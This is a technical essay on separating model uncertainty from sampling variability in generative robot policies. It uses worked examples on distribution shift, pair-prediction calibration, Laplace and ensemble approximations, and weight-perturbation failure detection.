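One objection is that the variance of sampled actions predicts failure, which would be strange if the spread had nothing to do with model uncertainty. In every simulated setting that *SAFE* covers, this variance separates failed runs from successful ones better than chance.

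The sampling score can predict failures without measuring model uncertainty, because model uncertainty is only one of the things that make a robot fail. Suppose a robot spends half its runs in scenes like case (a) and half in scenes like case (c). The plausible models agree in all of these scenes, so model uncertainty is 0. Suppose also that 20% of the runs in case (a) fail, because the policy redraws z at each decision and sometimes switches sides halfway past the obstacle, while only 2% of the runs in case (c) fail. About 91% of all failures then come from the high-spread scenes of case (a), compared with 45% of all successes. This gives the sampling score an AUROC of 0.73, a respectable result for a failure detector.

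If case (b) scenes replace the case (a) scenes, the sampling score becomes 0 in every run, and its AUROC falls to 0.5 however often the robot fails. So a correlation between the score and failure in one collection of runs depends on its mix of scenes and may not hold for a different mix.

FIPER raises an alarm only when both ACE is high and a separate detector warns of unfamiliar observations. One reason Römer and colleagues give in the FIPER paper is that diverse or imperfect demonstrations can make action uncertainty high for a while even in a successful run. Tang and colleagues report the same for token entropy, and they also find failed runs in which entropy is low most of the time. A policy that is sometimes confidently wrong would produce such failures, but so could a cup slipping from the gripper.

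### When the spread does contain ignorance

A more serious objection is that a network learns the spread of its actions from data, so the spread may itself reflect what the network failed to learn. Researchers describe this differently. Lee and Har write that the variability of sampled actions "primarily" reflects aleatoric uncertainty under a fixed model. In their paper on flow-based VLAs, Römer and colleagues treat the entropy of a single model as a simple estimate of total uncertainty and say that it "conflates" aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Keller and colleagues argue that a score computed from a single function cannot, by design, capture uncertainty about that function, but can still correlate with how well the training data cover a situation.

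Keller and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument. In the entropy identity, the entropy of one policy is only one of the values averaged in the expected entropy. It estimates the total only if that policy's distribution matches the posterior predictive distribution, which ordinary training on demonstrations doesn't ensure for observations far from the data. Keller and colleagues do allow an indirect link, since the biases of trained networks, or estimates of randomness that become unreliable away from the training data, may widen the spread in unfamiliar situations. But this isn't guaranteed, and the spread could just as well shrink.

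The spread can also reflect the model's ignorance in familiar situations. Suppose demonstrators always pass a cup on the side away from its handle, but the policy's vision network is too coarse to see which way the handle points. The policy will learn to go left half the time and right the other half. Retraining the same architecture from a different random start will give the same even split, so the between-model term is 0 and the formula counts the entire spread as within-model variance, which Lee and Har would label aleatoric. By the definitions given earlier, however, this uncertainty is epistemic, because a better vision network would predict the demonstrators' choice from the same images.

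So the spread of one model's samples can partly reflect the model's ignorance. But we can't tell from the even split whether it does, because the split would look the same if the demonstrators had chosen by tossing a coin.

#### A network trained to output the average

A stronger objection is that model uncertainty can be put into the samples on purpose. Suppose we train a third network to imitate an even mixture of the actions of models A and B from case (b). This network has one fixed set of weights and goes left or right with equal probability, so its sampling variability includes all of the disagreement between A and B. More generally, a network trained to output the posterior predictive distribution has a spread equal to the *total* uncertainty.

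This is a good reply to the claim that model uncertainty can't appear in one network's samples. The conclusion from the four premises is weaker and still holds. The third network produces the same samples as either model in case (a), where the disagreement was 0. Someone who knows that a network outputs the posterior predictive distribution can read the total from its samples, but the between-model part could be anything from none of that total to all of it.

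*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) describes the same ambiguity in a network that gives heads a probability of 50%. The network may have learned that the coin is fair, or it may be averaging over two coins with opposite biases that it cannot distinguish. Both predictions are calibrated, meaning that heads comes up about half the time when the network gives it a probability of 50%. The calibration of single predictions therefore can't show whether the 50% reflects the randomness of a fair coin or missing information about the coin's bias.

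Sampling the network twice with fresh noise doesn't help, because the two outputs are independent draws from the averaged distribution. Two samples from the third network therefore match half the time. The earlier test with urns worked because both balls came from the same urn. The equivalent for a policy would be two independent actions by a demonstrator in the same scene.

### Separating the parts by predicting pairs

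Johnson and colleagues build this second draw into training. For every input x, they collect two independent responses from the real process, such as two people's labels for one image, and train a network to predict the pair. The network can then predict the second response with or without the first as input. They call using the first response "cheating", like a student looking at a neighbour's answer. As with the urns, the first response helps only if the network has not already learned the true distribution.

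The mathematics is short. Let p(y | x) be the true probability of response y. Given x, the two responses are independent, so the probability that both equal y is p(y | x)². Now average over all the inputs that the network fails to distinguish. A calibrated network's probability for the pair (y, y) is the average of p², and its probability for a single y is the average of p. The first minus the square of the second is the variance of p(y | x) across those inputs, which is the uncertainty about the true probability. Writing q(y) for the network's probability of y, and q(y | y) for its probability of y after seeing y once, this variance is

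V(y) = q(y) · (q(y | y) − q(y))

For a coin known to be fair, q(heads) and q(heads | heads) are both 0.5, so V is 0. Suppose instead that the network cannot distinguish a coin that lands heads 90% of the time from one that lands heads 10% of the time. The chance of two heads is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, so q(heads | heads) is 0.41/0.5 = 0.82 and V is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. This is correct because each coin's true probability of heads is 0.4 away from the predicted 0.5, and 0.4² = 0.16.

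Johnson and colleagues prove that a model's predictions of pairs are calibrated if and only if they give both the correct average of the true probabilities and the correct variation around it. So for at least 95% of inputs with a given V, the true probability lies within √(V/0.05) of the prediction. When V = 0.0005, that margin is 0.1.

In a calibrated network, the share of outputs that the real process would never produce is at most 1 minus the average of a second quantity, the ratio q(y) / q(y | y). Suppose demonstrators always go the same way in a given scene, but the network's inputs don't show which way. The network goes left with probability 0.5, and would predict left with probability 1 after one demonstration of going left. The ratio is 0.5, so at most half of the network's actions are ones no demonstrator would take, and in this example exactly half are. If demonstrators really do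 choose at random, as the samples in case (a) suggest, the ratio is 1 and the limit is 0. The robot can compute the ratio without a demonstrator present by scoring its own proposed action twice, once normally and once as if a demonstrator had just taken the same action.

#### Evidence from images and a frozen lake

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with labels from more than 50 people per image. That is enough labels to estimate the true distribution well, so an uncertainty estimate can be checked against the network's actual error. An ensemble of eight separately trained networks predicted an average squared error of 0.014, but its actual error was 0.053. The better of two networks trained on pairs predicted 0.054, and its actual error was 0.052. When the researchers made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling the central pixels of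 the images, the ensemble's actual error rose to 0.148, while its estimate stayed at 0.014. The pair-trained network predicted 0.153, and its actual error was 0.150.

The ensemble result matters for robots too, because it shows that disagreement between models can fail to reveal what none of them has learned. All eight networks had presumably failed to learn the same patterns, just as no copy of the policy could see the cup handle. But the test images resembled the training images, so the result doesn't show how either method behaves under distribution shift.

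Their experiment closest to robotics is a small grid world in which an agent can take a shortcut across a frozen lake. In each episode, one random patch of the lake is unsafe. The experts always see the patch and avoid it, but the learner sees it only half the time. When the patch is hidden, a plain imitator samples from all the paths experts have taken, including some that cross the unsafe patch in the current episode. With pair training, the ratio is low for these risky paths, because one expert's path is evidence about where the patch is and so about where a second expert would go. Rejecting paths with a low ratio left the agent with safe ones.

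The uncertainty about the patch is aleatoric relative to what the learner sees, like that about the mug behind the box, but it is ignorance relative to what the experts see. Pair prediction measures this ignorance, since both experts in a pair see the same patch. An engineer probably wants to know this here, because the demonstrations are safe only thanks to information that the learner lacks.

#### What the method requires

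These guarantees assume that the network's predictions of pairs are calibrated, and training encourages this only for inputs like those in the training data. In another experiment, a language model made statements about digits of π. The ratio should never exceed 1, but in rare cases it reached 10,000 or more, mostly when the model had produced a garbled first statement unlike its training data. An unfamiliar observation might well make a robot policy's ratio unreliable in the same way.

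The approach also needs data that are hard to collect for robots. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends it from pairs to k responses per input. The paper's main stated limitation is that the method needs several independent responses to the same input, and it adds that the number of examples required grows with the number of possible responses raised to the power k. For a single action dimension with 256 bins, k = 2 already means 65,536 combinations. Crowdsourced image labels easily provide several responses per input, but robot demonstrations seldom do. Two people would have to act from exactly the same state, and their motions diverge after the first moment, so later observations no longer form pairs. A simulator can restore a saved state, which would make paired demonstrations possible there, although every chosen moment would have to be recorded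 twice.

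## How the two come apart under distribution shift

Training does not directly constrain a policy's actions at observations unlike any demonstration. Those actions depend on how the fitted function continues beyond the data. Many functions fit the data equally well, and a network's tendency to learn some of them rather than others is its inductive bias. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* that a model learns the distribution of outputs only in the region its training data come from. The true distribution can be very different outside that region.

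When an observation is unfamiliar, a generative policy's inductive bias determines the spread of its actions as well as their average. In a flow-matching policy, the demonstrations do not constrain how closely the velocity field brings together samples that start from different values of the noise z. The sampled actions may therefore be tightly bunched or widely scattered, and neither is good evidence of how much demonstrators would vary in that situation.

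### A line fitted to 25 demonstrations

Linear regression is simple enough to calculate both kinds of uncertainty exactly. Suppose a cup stands a distance x to the right of the middle of a table, and a demonstrator moves the gripper a distance a to the right to reach it. Both distances are in decimetres. The model is

a = wx + noise

where the noise is Gaussian with variance 0.01, which is a standard deviation of 1 cm. Before seeing any data, we give the slope w a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. We then collect 25 demonstrations, all with the cup 2 cm to one side of the middle or the other, so |x| = 0.2.

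By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of w is proportional to the prior times the likelihood of the demonstrations:

exp(−w²/2) · ∏ exp(−(a_i − w·x_i)² / (2 × 0.01))

The exponent is quadratic in w, so the posterior is Gaussian too. One over its variance is the total coefficient of −w²/2:

1 + Σ x_i² / 0.01 = 1 + (25 × 0.04) / 0.01 = 101

The posterior variance of w is therefore 1/101, or about 0.0099. Multiplying w by x multiplies its variance by x², so the total variance of a new action is

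x²/101 + 0.01

These are the between-model and within-model terms of the law of total variance.

| Position of the cup | Model term | Sampling variance | Model term's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.2 (2 cm) | 0.0004 | 0.01 | 4% |
| x = 3 (30 cm) | 0.089 | 0.01 | 90% |

The standard deviation due to model uncertainty grows from 2 mm to 3 cm. A generative policy for this task would output a = ŵx + 0.1z, where ŵ is the fitted slope and z is drawn from a standard Gaussian. Redrawing z gives a standard deviation of 1 cm at both cup positions, so an engineer who looked only at the samples would see no sign that the cup had moved far outside the demonstrations.

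New data reduce the model term, but how much depends on where we collect them. One demonstration at x = 3 adds 9/0.01 = 900 to the 101, which lowers the model term there to 9/1001, or about 0.009. The same reduction would take 225 demonstrations at |x| = 0.2. The sampling variance remains 0.01 either way.

### What changes in a deep network

This result requires the true relation to be a straight line through the origin, the noise to have a known, constant variance, and the posterior to be simple enough to calculate. None of these conditions holds for a deep network trained on camera images.

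Suppose the gripper can reach only 10 cm to the side, so demonstrators stop there however far away the cup is. If the fitted slope is close to 1, the model still predicts a movement of about 30 cm at x = 3. The 20 cm error is more than six times the total standard deviation of 3.1 cm. The model term is much too small because the posterior contains only straight lines. A deep network can represent the bend, but demonstrations at 2 cm don't show that the bend is at 10 cm.

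The noise variance causes a different problem. A network usually learns it from the data as a function of the observation. Let the logarithm of the variance be b + c|x|, where b and c are learned. Demonstrations at |x| = 0.2 can determine only the sum b + 0.2c, so slopes of c = 1 and c = −1 can fit them equally well. At x = 3, however, these slopes give variances of 0.16 and 0.0006, which correspond to spreads of 4 cm and 2.5 mm. The spread the policy shows therefore depends on its inductive bias.

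Averaging over the two slopes gives a variance of about 0.08, eight times the value near the data. *JUCAL* describes the same effect in classifiers. Where epistemic uncertainty is high, we don't know whether aleatoric uncertainty is high or low, and averaging over the possibilities can produce a high estimate. A single trained policy has only one of the two slopes, so it doesn't provide this average.

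In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) tested vision models on unrelated datasets and found that estimated epistemic uncertainty rose considerably while estimated aleatoric uncertainty stayed about the same. But in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Valdenegro-Toro and Mori (2022) found an unexpected interaction between the two estimates in deep networks. The aleatoric estimate may therefore stay constant on unfamiliar inputs in some networks and change in others, and a constant estimate would not show that the real variation is constant.

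The posterior is also far too complicated to calculate for a VLA, so engineers have to approximate it.

### Confident and wrong

A shift can leave the samples tightly bunched around the wrong action. This may have happened in a run that Lee and Har illustrate, where π0.5 puts the bowl down at the plate's old position although the cameras show the plate somewhere else. They don't give the spread of sampled actions for this run, so we can't tell whether the samples were tightly bunched. Across all the runs with moved objects in the same suite, though, the spread tended to be higher when the robot failed.

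Zhou and colleagues describe similar behaviour. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot reached for its usual position and closed the gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, the robot made nearly the same movement as before. These results suggest that the policies repeat familiar motions, but don't measure how much the actions would vary if someone redrew z at a single observation.

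#### Shortcuts in the training data

One explanation for such failures is shortcut learning, in which a policy relies on a feature that is irrelevant to the task but happened to accompany the right action during training. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, deliberately created a shortcut. They fine-tuned π0 on two sets of demonstrations from a real robot arm. Every demonstration in one set used camera viewpoint A and instruction C, and every demonstration in the other used viewpoint B and instruction D. When they gave instruction D from viewpoint A, the policy carried out instruction C. Its success rate on swapped combinations was 20%.

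Xing and colleagues also derived how strongly viewpoint and instruction predict each other when two sets of demonstrations share neither. On a scale from 0 to 1, the dependence is

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total entropy, in bits, of the instructions and viewpoints within the two sets. With one of each per set, C is 0 and the dependence is 1, so a policy can fit the data by looking at either. With four equally common instructions and four equally common viewpoints per set, C is 8 and the dependence falls to 1/3. This assumes that instructions and viewpoints vary independently within each set. In a simulated experiment that broke this assumption by giving each task its own viewpoint, raising the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 reduced a smaller VLA's success on new combinations to zero.

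"Follow the instruction" and "follow the camera" fit the original demonstrations equally well but predict different actions for the swapped combinations. A posterior that included both rules would show high model uncertainty there. But a single policy that has learned to follow the camera could produce the same wrong action for every z. Retraining it might not expose the problem either. Xing and colleagues suspect that networks favour whichever feature differs more between the sets, which in the robot data they studied is usually the image. If every retrained copy follows the camera, they will all produce the same wrong action.

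Adding demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints raised success on the swapped combinations from 20% to 75%, and the researchers no longer saw the shortcut. The new data do not rule out the shortcut, because a policy that follows the instruction for the third object and the camera for the other two would still fit every demonstration. Training presumably produced the simpler rule of always following the instruction, so the improvement also depended on inductive bias.

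#### Replaying a demonstration

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, tested a more extreme shift. They trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, one for each position of the cup, and then showed it pictures of a cat and a dog. The policy still produced a motion that closely matched one of the 30. Across their unfamiliar images, it kept reproducing one or two of the demonstrations. They propose that such policies work much like a lookup table, finding the most similar training image and replaying the motion paired with it.

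Their score measures how closely a motion matches a demonstration, so it is only indirect evidence about sampling variability. They also limit the explanation to small datasets and acknowledge that policies trained on much more data may generalise properly.

### Erratic samples

Under other shifts, the sampled actions vary widely. One sample might send the gripper towards the cup, another towards the table edge and a third towards no clear target. This spread is a useful warning, but it comes from how the network extrapolates and may not match the amount of model uncertainty.

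Sampling variability might rise on unfamiliar observations for several reasons. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often drift towards a constant. This constant is close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input. For models that predict a mean and a variance, this constant prediction has a high variance because it has to cover all the training outputs.

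Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce features that overlap less with the directions the network's weight matrices respond to. The signal from the input shrinks as it passes through the layers, until constants stored in the network dominate the output. Suppose demonstrators always pass an obstacle on the left (−1) in half of the training scenes and on the right (+1) in the other half, for reasons visible in the images. The variance of the policy's actions in each familiar scene is then close to 0. If the policy stops responding to the image, its best constant prediction is an even split between −1 and +1, with a variance of 1.

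Kang and colleagues observed this drift on eight image and text datasets, with exceptions such as inputs designed to fool the network. They did not test robots. He and colleagues' diffusion policy does not seem to fit the pattern. It drew on only one or two of the 30 demonstrations, whereas a policy that had reverted to the overall distribution of training actions would have drawn on all of them.

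The spread could also rise if the policy acts like a lookup table. When He and colleagues placed the cup between training positions, the policy reproduced the motion for one of the four nearest training positions. If z influences which of the four motions the policy reproduces, repeated samples will differ more between training positions than at one, even though demonstrators would all reach for the same point.

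Before Keller and colleagues added demonstrations, their VLA's sampled actions varied more on the seven target tasks that had none than on the three that had some. Across the ten tasks, the rank correlation between the entropy of the sampled actions and the lack of demonstrations was 0.64. It fell to 0.21 once every task had at least a few demonstrations. This fits the indirect link between action spread and demonstration coverage that Keller and colleagues allow for, but it is a tendency of one architecture on one benchmark, so an engineer would have to check it again for a different policy.

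### Wide but harmless

A large spread in the sampled actions can also be appropriate in a new setting. Suppose demonstrators passed obstacles on both sides, and the robot moves to a kitchen where an obstacle stands in the middle of its path more often than before. The policy will go left in some samples and right in others, and both routes are safe as long as the robot doesn't change sides halfway.

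This can still trigger a false alarm if the engineer set the threshold using runs in which the path was usually clear. Sampled actions vary more because the robot meets more scenes with more than one reasonable action, even though model uncertainty about each scene has not increased.

### New but handled correctly

Many changes don't hurt performance. For example, π0.5 rarely failed when Lee and Har changed the appearance of the objects in the spatial suite. A policy that has learned to ignore colour will produce about the same actions, with about the same spread, for a red cup as for a blue one.

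Zhou and colleagues think much of the apparent robustness to changed objects comes from overfitting, so this success does not necessarily mean that the policy understands the scene. When they replaced the salad dressing with a can of soup, the robot picked up the soup. A policy that makes little use of an object's appearance will handle a new colour well, but it will also treat the wrong object as the right one.

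### Novelty, ignorance, variability and failure

Novelty depends on the observation and the training data. Model uncertainty also depends on which functions the model class allows and how their predictions differ. Sampling variability is a property of one trained policy at one observation, while the probability of failure depends on the policy, the robot's hardware, the surroundings and the definition of success. The table gives five cases in which these four quantities do not change together. Each pair differs in at least one row.

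| Case | Novelty | Model uncertainty | Sampling variability | Risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar obstacle that demonstrators pass on both sides | Low | Low | High | Low |
| New cup colour, which every plausible policy ignores | High | Low | Low | Low |
| New mug that some plausible policies always lift by the handle and others always by the rim | High | High | Low | Low |
| Moved plate, with every plausible policy aiming at the old position | High | Low | Low | High |
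| Familiar peg in a tight hole | Low | Low | Low | High |

The line fitted to 25 demonstrations shows most clearly how novelty and model uncertainty differ. No demonstration had the cup exactly in the middle, at x = 0, but the model term there is 0 because every line in the model passes through the origin. Distance from the data adds to model uncertainty only when plausible functions disagree there. *JUCAL* makes the related point that, in classification, an extreme example of a class can lie far from the training data and still clearly belong to that class.

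Whether an input counts as new also depends on whether its parts are compared separately or together. Keller and colleagues gave their policy a familiar scene with the instruction for another familiar task, whose objects were absent. Scores computed from the images or the instruction alone could not distinguish this combination from an ordinary one (AUROC 0.50), but a score based on features that mix all the inputs detected it essentially every time. Xing and colleagues' swapped viewpoints and instructions are new in the same sense, since training included each viewpoint and instruction but not the pairing.

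Plausible policies disagree about how to grip the new mug, so model uncertainty is high. Sampling variability is low because each policy consistently chooses the same grip, and either grip lifts the mug. Disagreement between policies is a reason to collect a demonstration only if the choice affects the task.

#### Familiar but difficult

A robot can fail at a task that its training data cover thoroughly. Suppose it has to put a peg into a hole with half a millimetre of clearance on each side, and its motors place the peg with a random error whose standard deviation is also half a millimetre. Every plausible policy aims at the centre of the hole, so redrawing z barely changes the action, but the robot misses 32% of the time. More demonstrations of the same motion won't help, although a more accurate arm or a policy that uses touch to guide the peg might.

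Failures under familiar conditions are common. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned for the LIBERO-10 suite on five of the suite's tasks. It failed in 43 of 100 runs with unaltered images. The same policy never failed in 100 runs with altered colours, which is odd enough to make the exact figures doubtful. In Keller and colleagues' experiments, after ten rounds of added demonstrations, 44% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between repeated runs of the same starting situation. Part of this variation may come from z, but none of it comes from how unfamiliar the starting situation was.

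A change can also be easy to detect and harmless. When Keller and colleagues added mild noise to the camera images, a score computed from the wrist camera alone separated the noisy images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.82, but they observed no loss of success. Across all the changes they tested, those that were easier to detect tended to lower success more, with rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.79. However, among the changes that their best score detected almost perfectly, some lowered success by less than 20 percentage points, while others made the robot fail every time.

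## Perturbing the weights to probe what the data left undetermined

To find out what the demonstrations left undetermined, an engineer has to compare policies with different weights that fit those demonstrations about equally well. Bayes' rule gives the plausibility of each setting of the weights:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) · p(θ) / p(D), where p(D) = ∫ p(D | θ) · p(θ) dθ

The prior p(θ) describes which weights are plausible before training, and the likelihood p(D | θ) measures how well a given setting of the weights predicts the demonstrations. The denominator p(D) averages the likelihood over every possible setting. Approximating that average on even a coarse grid with ten values per weight would take 10^N evaluations for N weights, and π0's vision-language network alone has 3 billion weights.

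Lee and Har give this integral as the reason nobody can calculate the exact posterior of a VLA. Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling avoids the integral by comparing two settings of the weights at a time, so that p(D) cancels. But each exact comparison requires a pass over the training data, and covering a space with billions of dimensions would take a great many comparisons. In practice, engineers have to approximate the posterior.

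### What the approximations cost

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights θ*. Its covariance is Σ = H⁻¹, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log-posterior at θ*. These derivatives measure how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from θ*. The variance is therefore larger in directions where moving the weights hardly changes the fit, because the data do little to determine the weights there.

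H has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 9 × 10¹⁸ entries for 3 billion weights. The usual shortcut is to approximate the posterior of only the last layer and keep all other weights fixed. Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues do this in *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026), using the flow-matching loss as the negative log-likelihood. For SmolVLA, a small flow-based VLA, their posterior takes up 75 MB, compared with 1.2 GB for a second copy of the policy. But all the methods they timed, most of which rely on such a posterior, took at least half a second per decision. Wang and Ji, in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks* (2024), point out that the Laplace approximation also needs the training data, which an engineer who has downloaded only the weights of a VLA may not have.

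A last-layer posterior is also limited to the information that earlier layers pass on. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues gave π0.5 the same scenes with specific, ordinary and vague instructions. With a plain last-layer posterior, the uncertainty scores hardly changed. When they added the policy's own embeddings of the images, the instruction and the robot's state to the last layer's input, all but one of the scores rose as the wording became vaguer. Vague wording mostly adds aleatoric uncertainty, so the rise is not clear evidence that the scores measure epistemic uncertainty. But the plain posterior's results do show that a last-layer posterior can miss a change in the input.

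Monte Carlo dropout is easier to set up. Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step. The Monte Carlo version keeps doing this after training and treats the resulting outputs as predictions from different plausible networks. It needs repeated passes through the network but no second set of weights. However, Lee and Har note that it does not directly suit a VLA pretrained without dropout.

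An ensemble avoids that restriction, but it requires training and running every copy. Keller and colleagues found that one extra copy of SmolVLA required about 15 GPU-hours. Initial training took about 4 GPU-hours, updates took 35 minutes in each of 15 rounds of added demonstrations, and computing the scores took the rest. Larger policies would need far more.

### From weight changes to action changes

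A cheaper idea is to keep one trained policy and add small random changes to its weights. Let δ be such a change. To first order, the action changes by Jδ, where J contains the derivatives of the action with respect to the weights at the current observation. J is the sensitivity of the action to the weights. If δ has mean 0 and covariance Σ, the covariance of the action is

Cov(a) ≈ E[(Jδ)(Jδ)ᵀ] = J · E[δδᵀ] · Jᵀ = JΣJᵀ

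When Σ is the posterior covariance and the policy is deterministic, this approximates the between-model variance. The result is large only if the action depends on weights that the data left undetermined.

Suppose the engineer does not know the posterior covariance and gives every weight independent noise of the same variance s². Then Σ is isotropic (the same in every direction), and the formula becomes s²JJᵀ. For a single component of the action, this is s² times the sum of its squared sensitivities to the weights. The training data no longer affect Σ, so they can influence the result only through J.

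A small example shows what this loses. Suppose a robot has to decide how hard to pull a drawer, and its policy is

a = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ is the load in a drawer with a handle and x₂ is the load in a drawer without one. Only one drawer is present at a time, so the other load is 0. The training set has 100 demonstrations with x₁ = 1 and only one with x₂ = 1, and the force that people use varies around the policy's line with variance 1. If the prior is very wide, the posterior variance of each weight is 1 divided by its number of demonstrations, which gives 0.01 for w₁ and 1 for w₂. The sensitivity J is just (x₁, x₂). The table compares the posterior with isotropic noise of variance 0.1.

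| Drawer | Variance from the posterior | Variance from isotropic noise |
|---|---|---|
| With a handle, x₁ = 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Without a handle, x₂ = 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| With a handle and twice the load, x₁ = 2 | 0.04 | 0.4 |

Isotropic noise gives 0.1 for either drawer at unit load, although the data determine one weight a hundred times more precisely than the other. Changing s² would not help because it scales the whole column equally. For the double load, the ranking is also wrong. Isotropic noise gives the heavy, familiar drawer four times the variance of the one without a handle, but the heavy drawer's posterior variance is 25 times smaller.

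Dropout has a related weakness. If it switches off each input with probability p and scales up the rest to compensate, a unit load gives an output variance of w²·p/(1 − p), where w is the weight on the load input. This variance depends on the size of the weight and not directly on how many demonstrations determined it.

#### Keeping the same weights through the sampler

In a flow-matching policy, J must account for every step of the sampler, and every step must use the same draw of the weights. Suppose a weight change adds a constant error e, with variance s², to the velocity. Over T steps of size 1/T, the errors add up to e, so the final action has variance s². If we drew new weights at each step, the errors would be independent and partly cancel, giving a variance of T · s²/T² = s²/T, which is ten times too small when there are ten steps.

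Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues prove that an earlier method, BayesDiff, has this problem. It treats the weights as independent of the partly finished sample they produced, and its variance estimate is at most a constant divided by T. A more accurate sampler therefore drives the estimate towards 0. In their two-dimensional test with 100 steps, BayesDiff's variance estimate was 1/46 of the one obtained by drawing weights from the posterior and holding them fixed.

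### When equal noise could work in a deep network

The drawer example is unfavourable to isotropic noise because a linear model's sensitivity to its weights is just its input, which training cannot change. In a deep network, this sensitivity also depends on the trained weights, so isotropic noise can reveal what the data left undetermined if training makes actions less sensitive at familiar observations than at unfamiliar ones.

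There is a plausible way for this to happen. Suppose a network fits its demonstrations closely, and we add isotropic noise of variance s² to its weights. To first order, its summed squared error on the demonstrations rises, on average, by

s² · Σ ‖J_i‖²

where J_i is the sensitivity at demonstration i and ‖J_i‖² is the sum of its squared entries. A network that tolerates weight noise on its training data must therefore have low sensitivity there. If training favours such networks, the noise should change familiar actions less than it otherwise would, while the sensitivity elsewhere remains unconstrained.

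An unconstrained score could still be low for the least familiar observations. If the signal from an unfamiliar input fades inside the network, as Kang and colleagues often observed, perturbing the early layers might barely change the action.

The noise must also be small enough that the perturbed policies still fit the demonstrations. Otherwise they are not plausible alternatives given the data, and their disagreement mostly reflects how easily noise degrades the network. The acceptable amount of noise may differ between layers.

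#### What Wang and Ji prove

Lee and Har cite Wang and Ji as a precedent for perturbing weights. Wang and Ji study classifiers and argue that, with unlimited training data and under mild conditions, adding a little isotropic Gaussian noise to the trained weights accurately approximates the posterior. They rely on the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which states that the posterior approaches a narrow Gaussian as data accumulate. For a finite dataset, they bound the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Their bound has the form

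distance ≤ √(KL / 2) + C₁ · d² / |D| + C₂ · d / √|D|

Here d is the number of weights and |D| is the number of training examples. C₁ and C₂ depend on the shape of the log-posterior. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the isotropic Gaussian and the Laplace approximation.

Wang and Ji conclude that the approximation is good when |D| is much larger than d². No VLA comes close. At 50 actions a second, 10,000 hours of robot data contain 1.8 billion time steps, but for a model with 3 billion weights, d² is 9 × 10¹⁸. The dataset would have to be about five billion times larger to equal d². Wang and Ji acknowledge that their assumptions are hard to meet, but they think the assumptions need not hold strictly if the dataset is large enough and is augmented with altered copies of its examples.

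More data would not remove the first term of the bound. In the drawer example, this KL is smallest at an isotropic variance of about 0.02, where it is 1.6 and the first term is 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. With a hundred times as many demonstrations of each drawer, the two weights' posterior variances would fall to 0.0001 and 0.01. The best isotropic variance would also shrink, but the posterior variances would still differ by a factor of 100, so the first term would remain 0.9. Wang and Ji's claim that the whole bound goes to 0 with unlimited data holds only if the data determine every direction equally well, which the Bernstein–von Mises theorem does not imply.

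They also argue that if a sufficiently complex network has unlimited training data around an input, the sensitivity of its output to the weights (the derivative with respect to them) is 0 there. This is plausible for a classifier that has learned to give the correct class a probability near 1, because the probability flattens out as it nears its maximum. If it also held for robot policies, squared sensitivity alone would distinguish familiar observations from unfamiliar ones, but it does not hold for policies that output continuous actions. If the last layer adds a trainable constant to the action, for instance, the sensitivity to that constant is 1 at every observation. Training on squared error makes the errors small but can leave the sensitivities large.

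Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether isotropic noise tracks missing data in a VLA. PFD detected failures better than action sampling on average in Lee and Har's tests, which is consistent with the idea but does not establish why PFD works.

### Perturbation-based failure detection

Lee and Har's method, perturbation-based failure detection (PFD), comes from work on language models. They cite *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2025), which turns existing adapters, small trained additions to a model's weights, into approximate distributions without further training. *TokUR* (2026) perturbs weights within a low-rank subspace to estimate uncertainty about individual tokens (words or word fragments). *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2026) uses random noise to detect fabricated output. π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT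 output continuous actions without the explicit probabilities that language models give for each possible next token, so PFD measures disagreement as the variance of the actions.

Each layer of a transformer, the type of network used in VLAs, contains a subnetwork called an MLP, which widens the layer's internal representation and then narrows it. PFD perturbs only the matrix that does the narrowing, called the down-projection, in every layer except the first. The perturbed layers are in the vision-language network that comes before the action expert in π0.5, and in the two vision encoders in OpenVLA-OFT. Lee and Har chose these parts to target uncertainty in how the model interprets the observation.

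The procedure has six steps:

1. For a matrix W₀ with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, draw A, with d_out rows and r columns, and B, with d_in rows and r columns. Every entry is an independent standard Gaussian number. Lee and Har use r = 64.
2. Compute the perturbation ΔW = (σ / √d_in) · ABᵀ and use W₀ + ΔW in place of W₀. The constant σ sets its strength.
3. Repeat the first two steps to make four perturbed policies. With the original policy, this gives K = 5 variants. Keep the same perturbations for the whole run.
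4. At each decision, give all five variants the same observation and the same generation noise z, so that only the weights differ.
5. Compute the average variance across the five action chunks, as in the sampling score.
6. Average the result over the last five decisions to obtain the failure score. The robot carries out only the original policy's actions.

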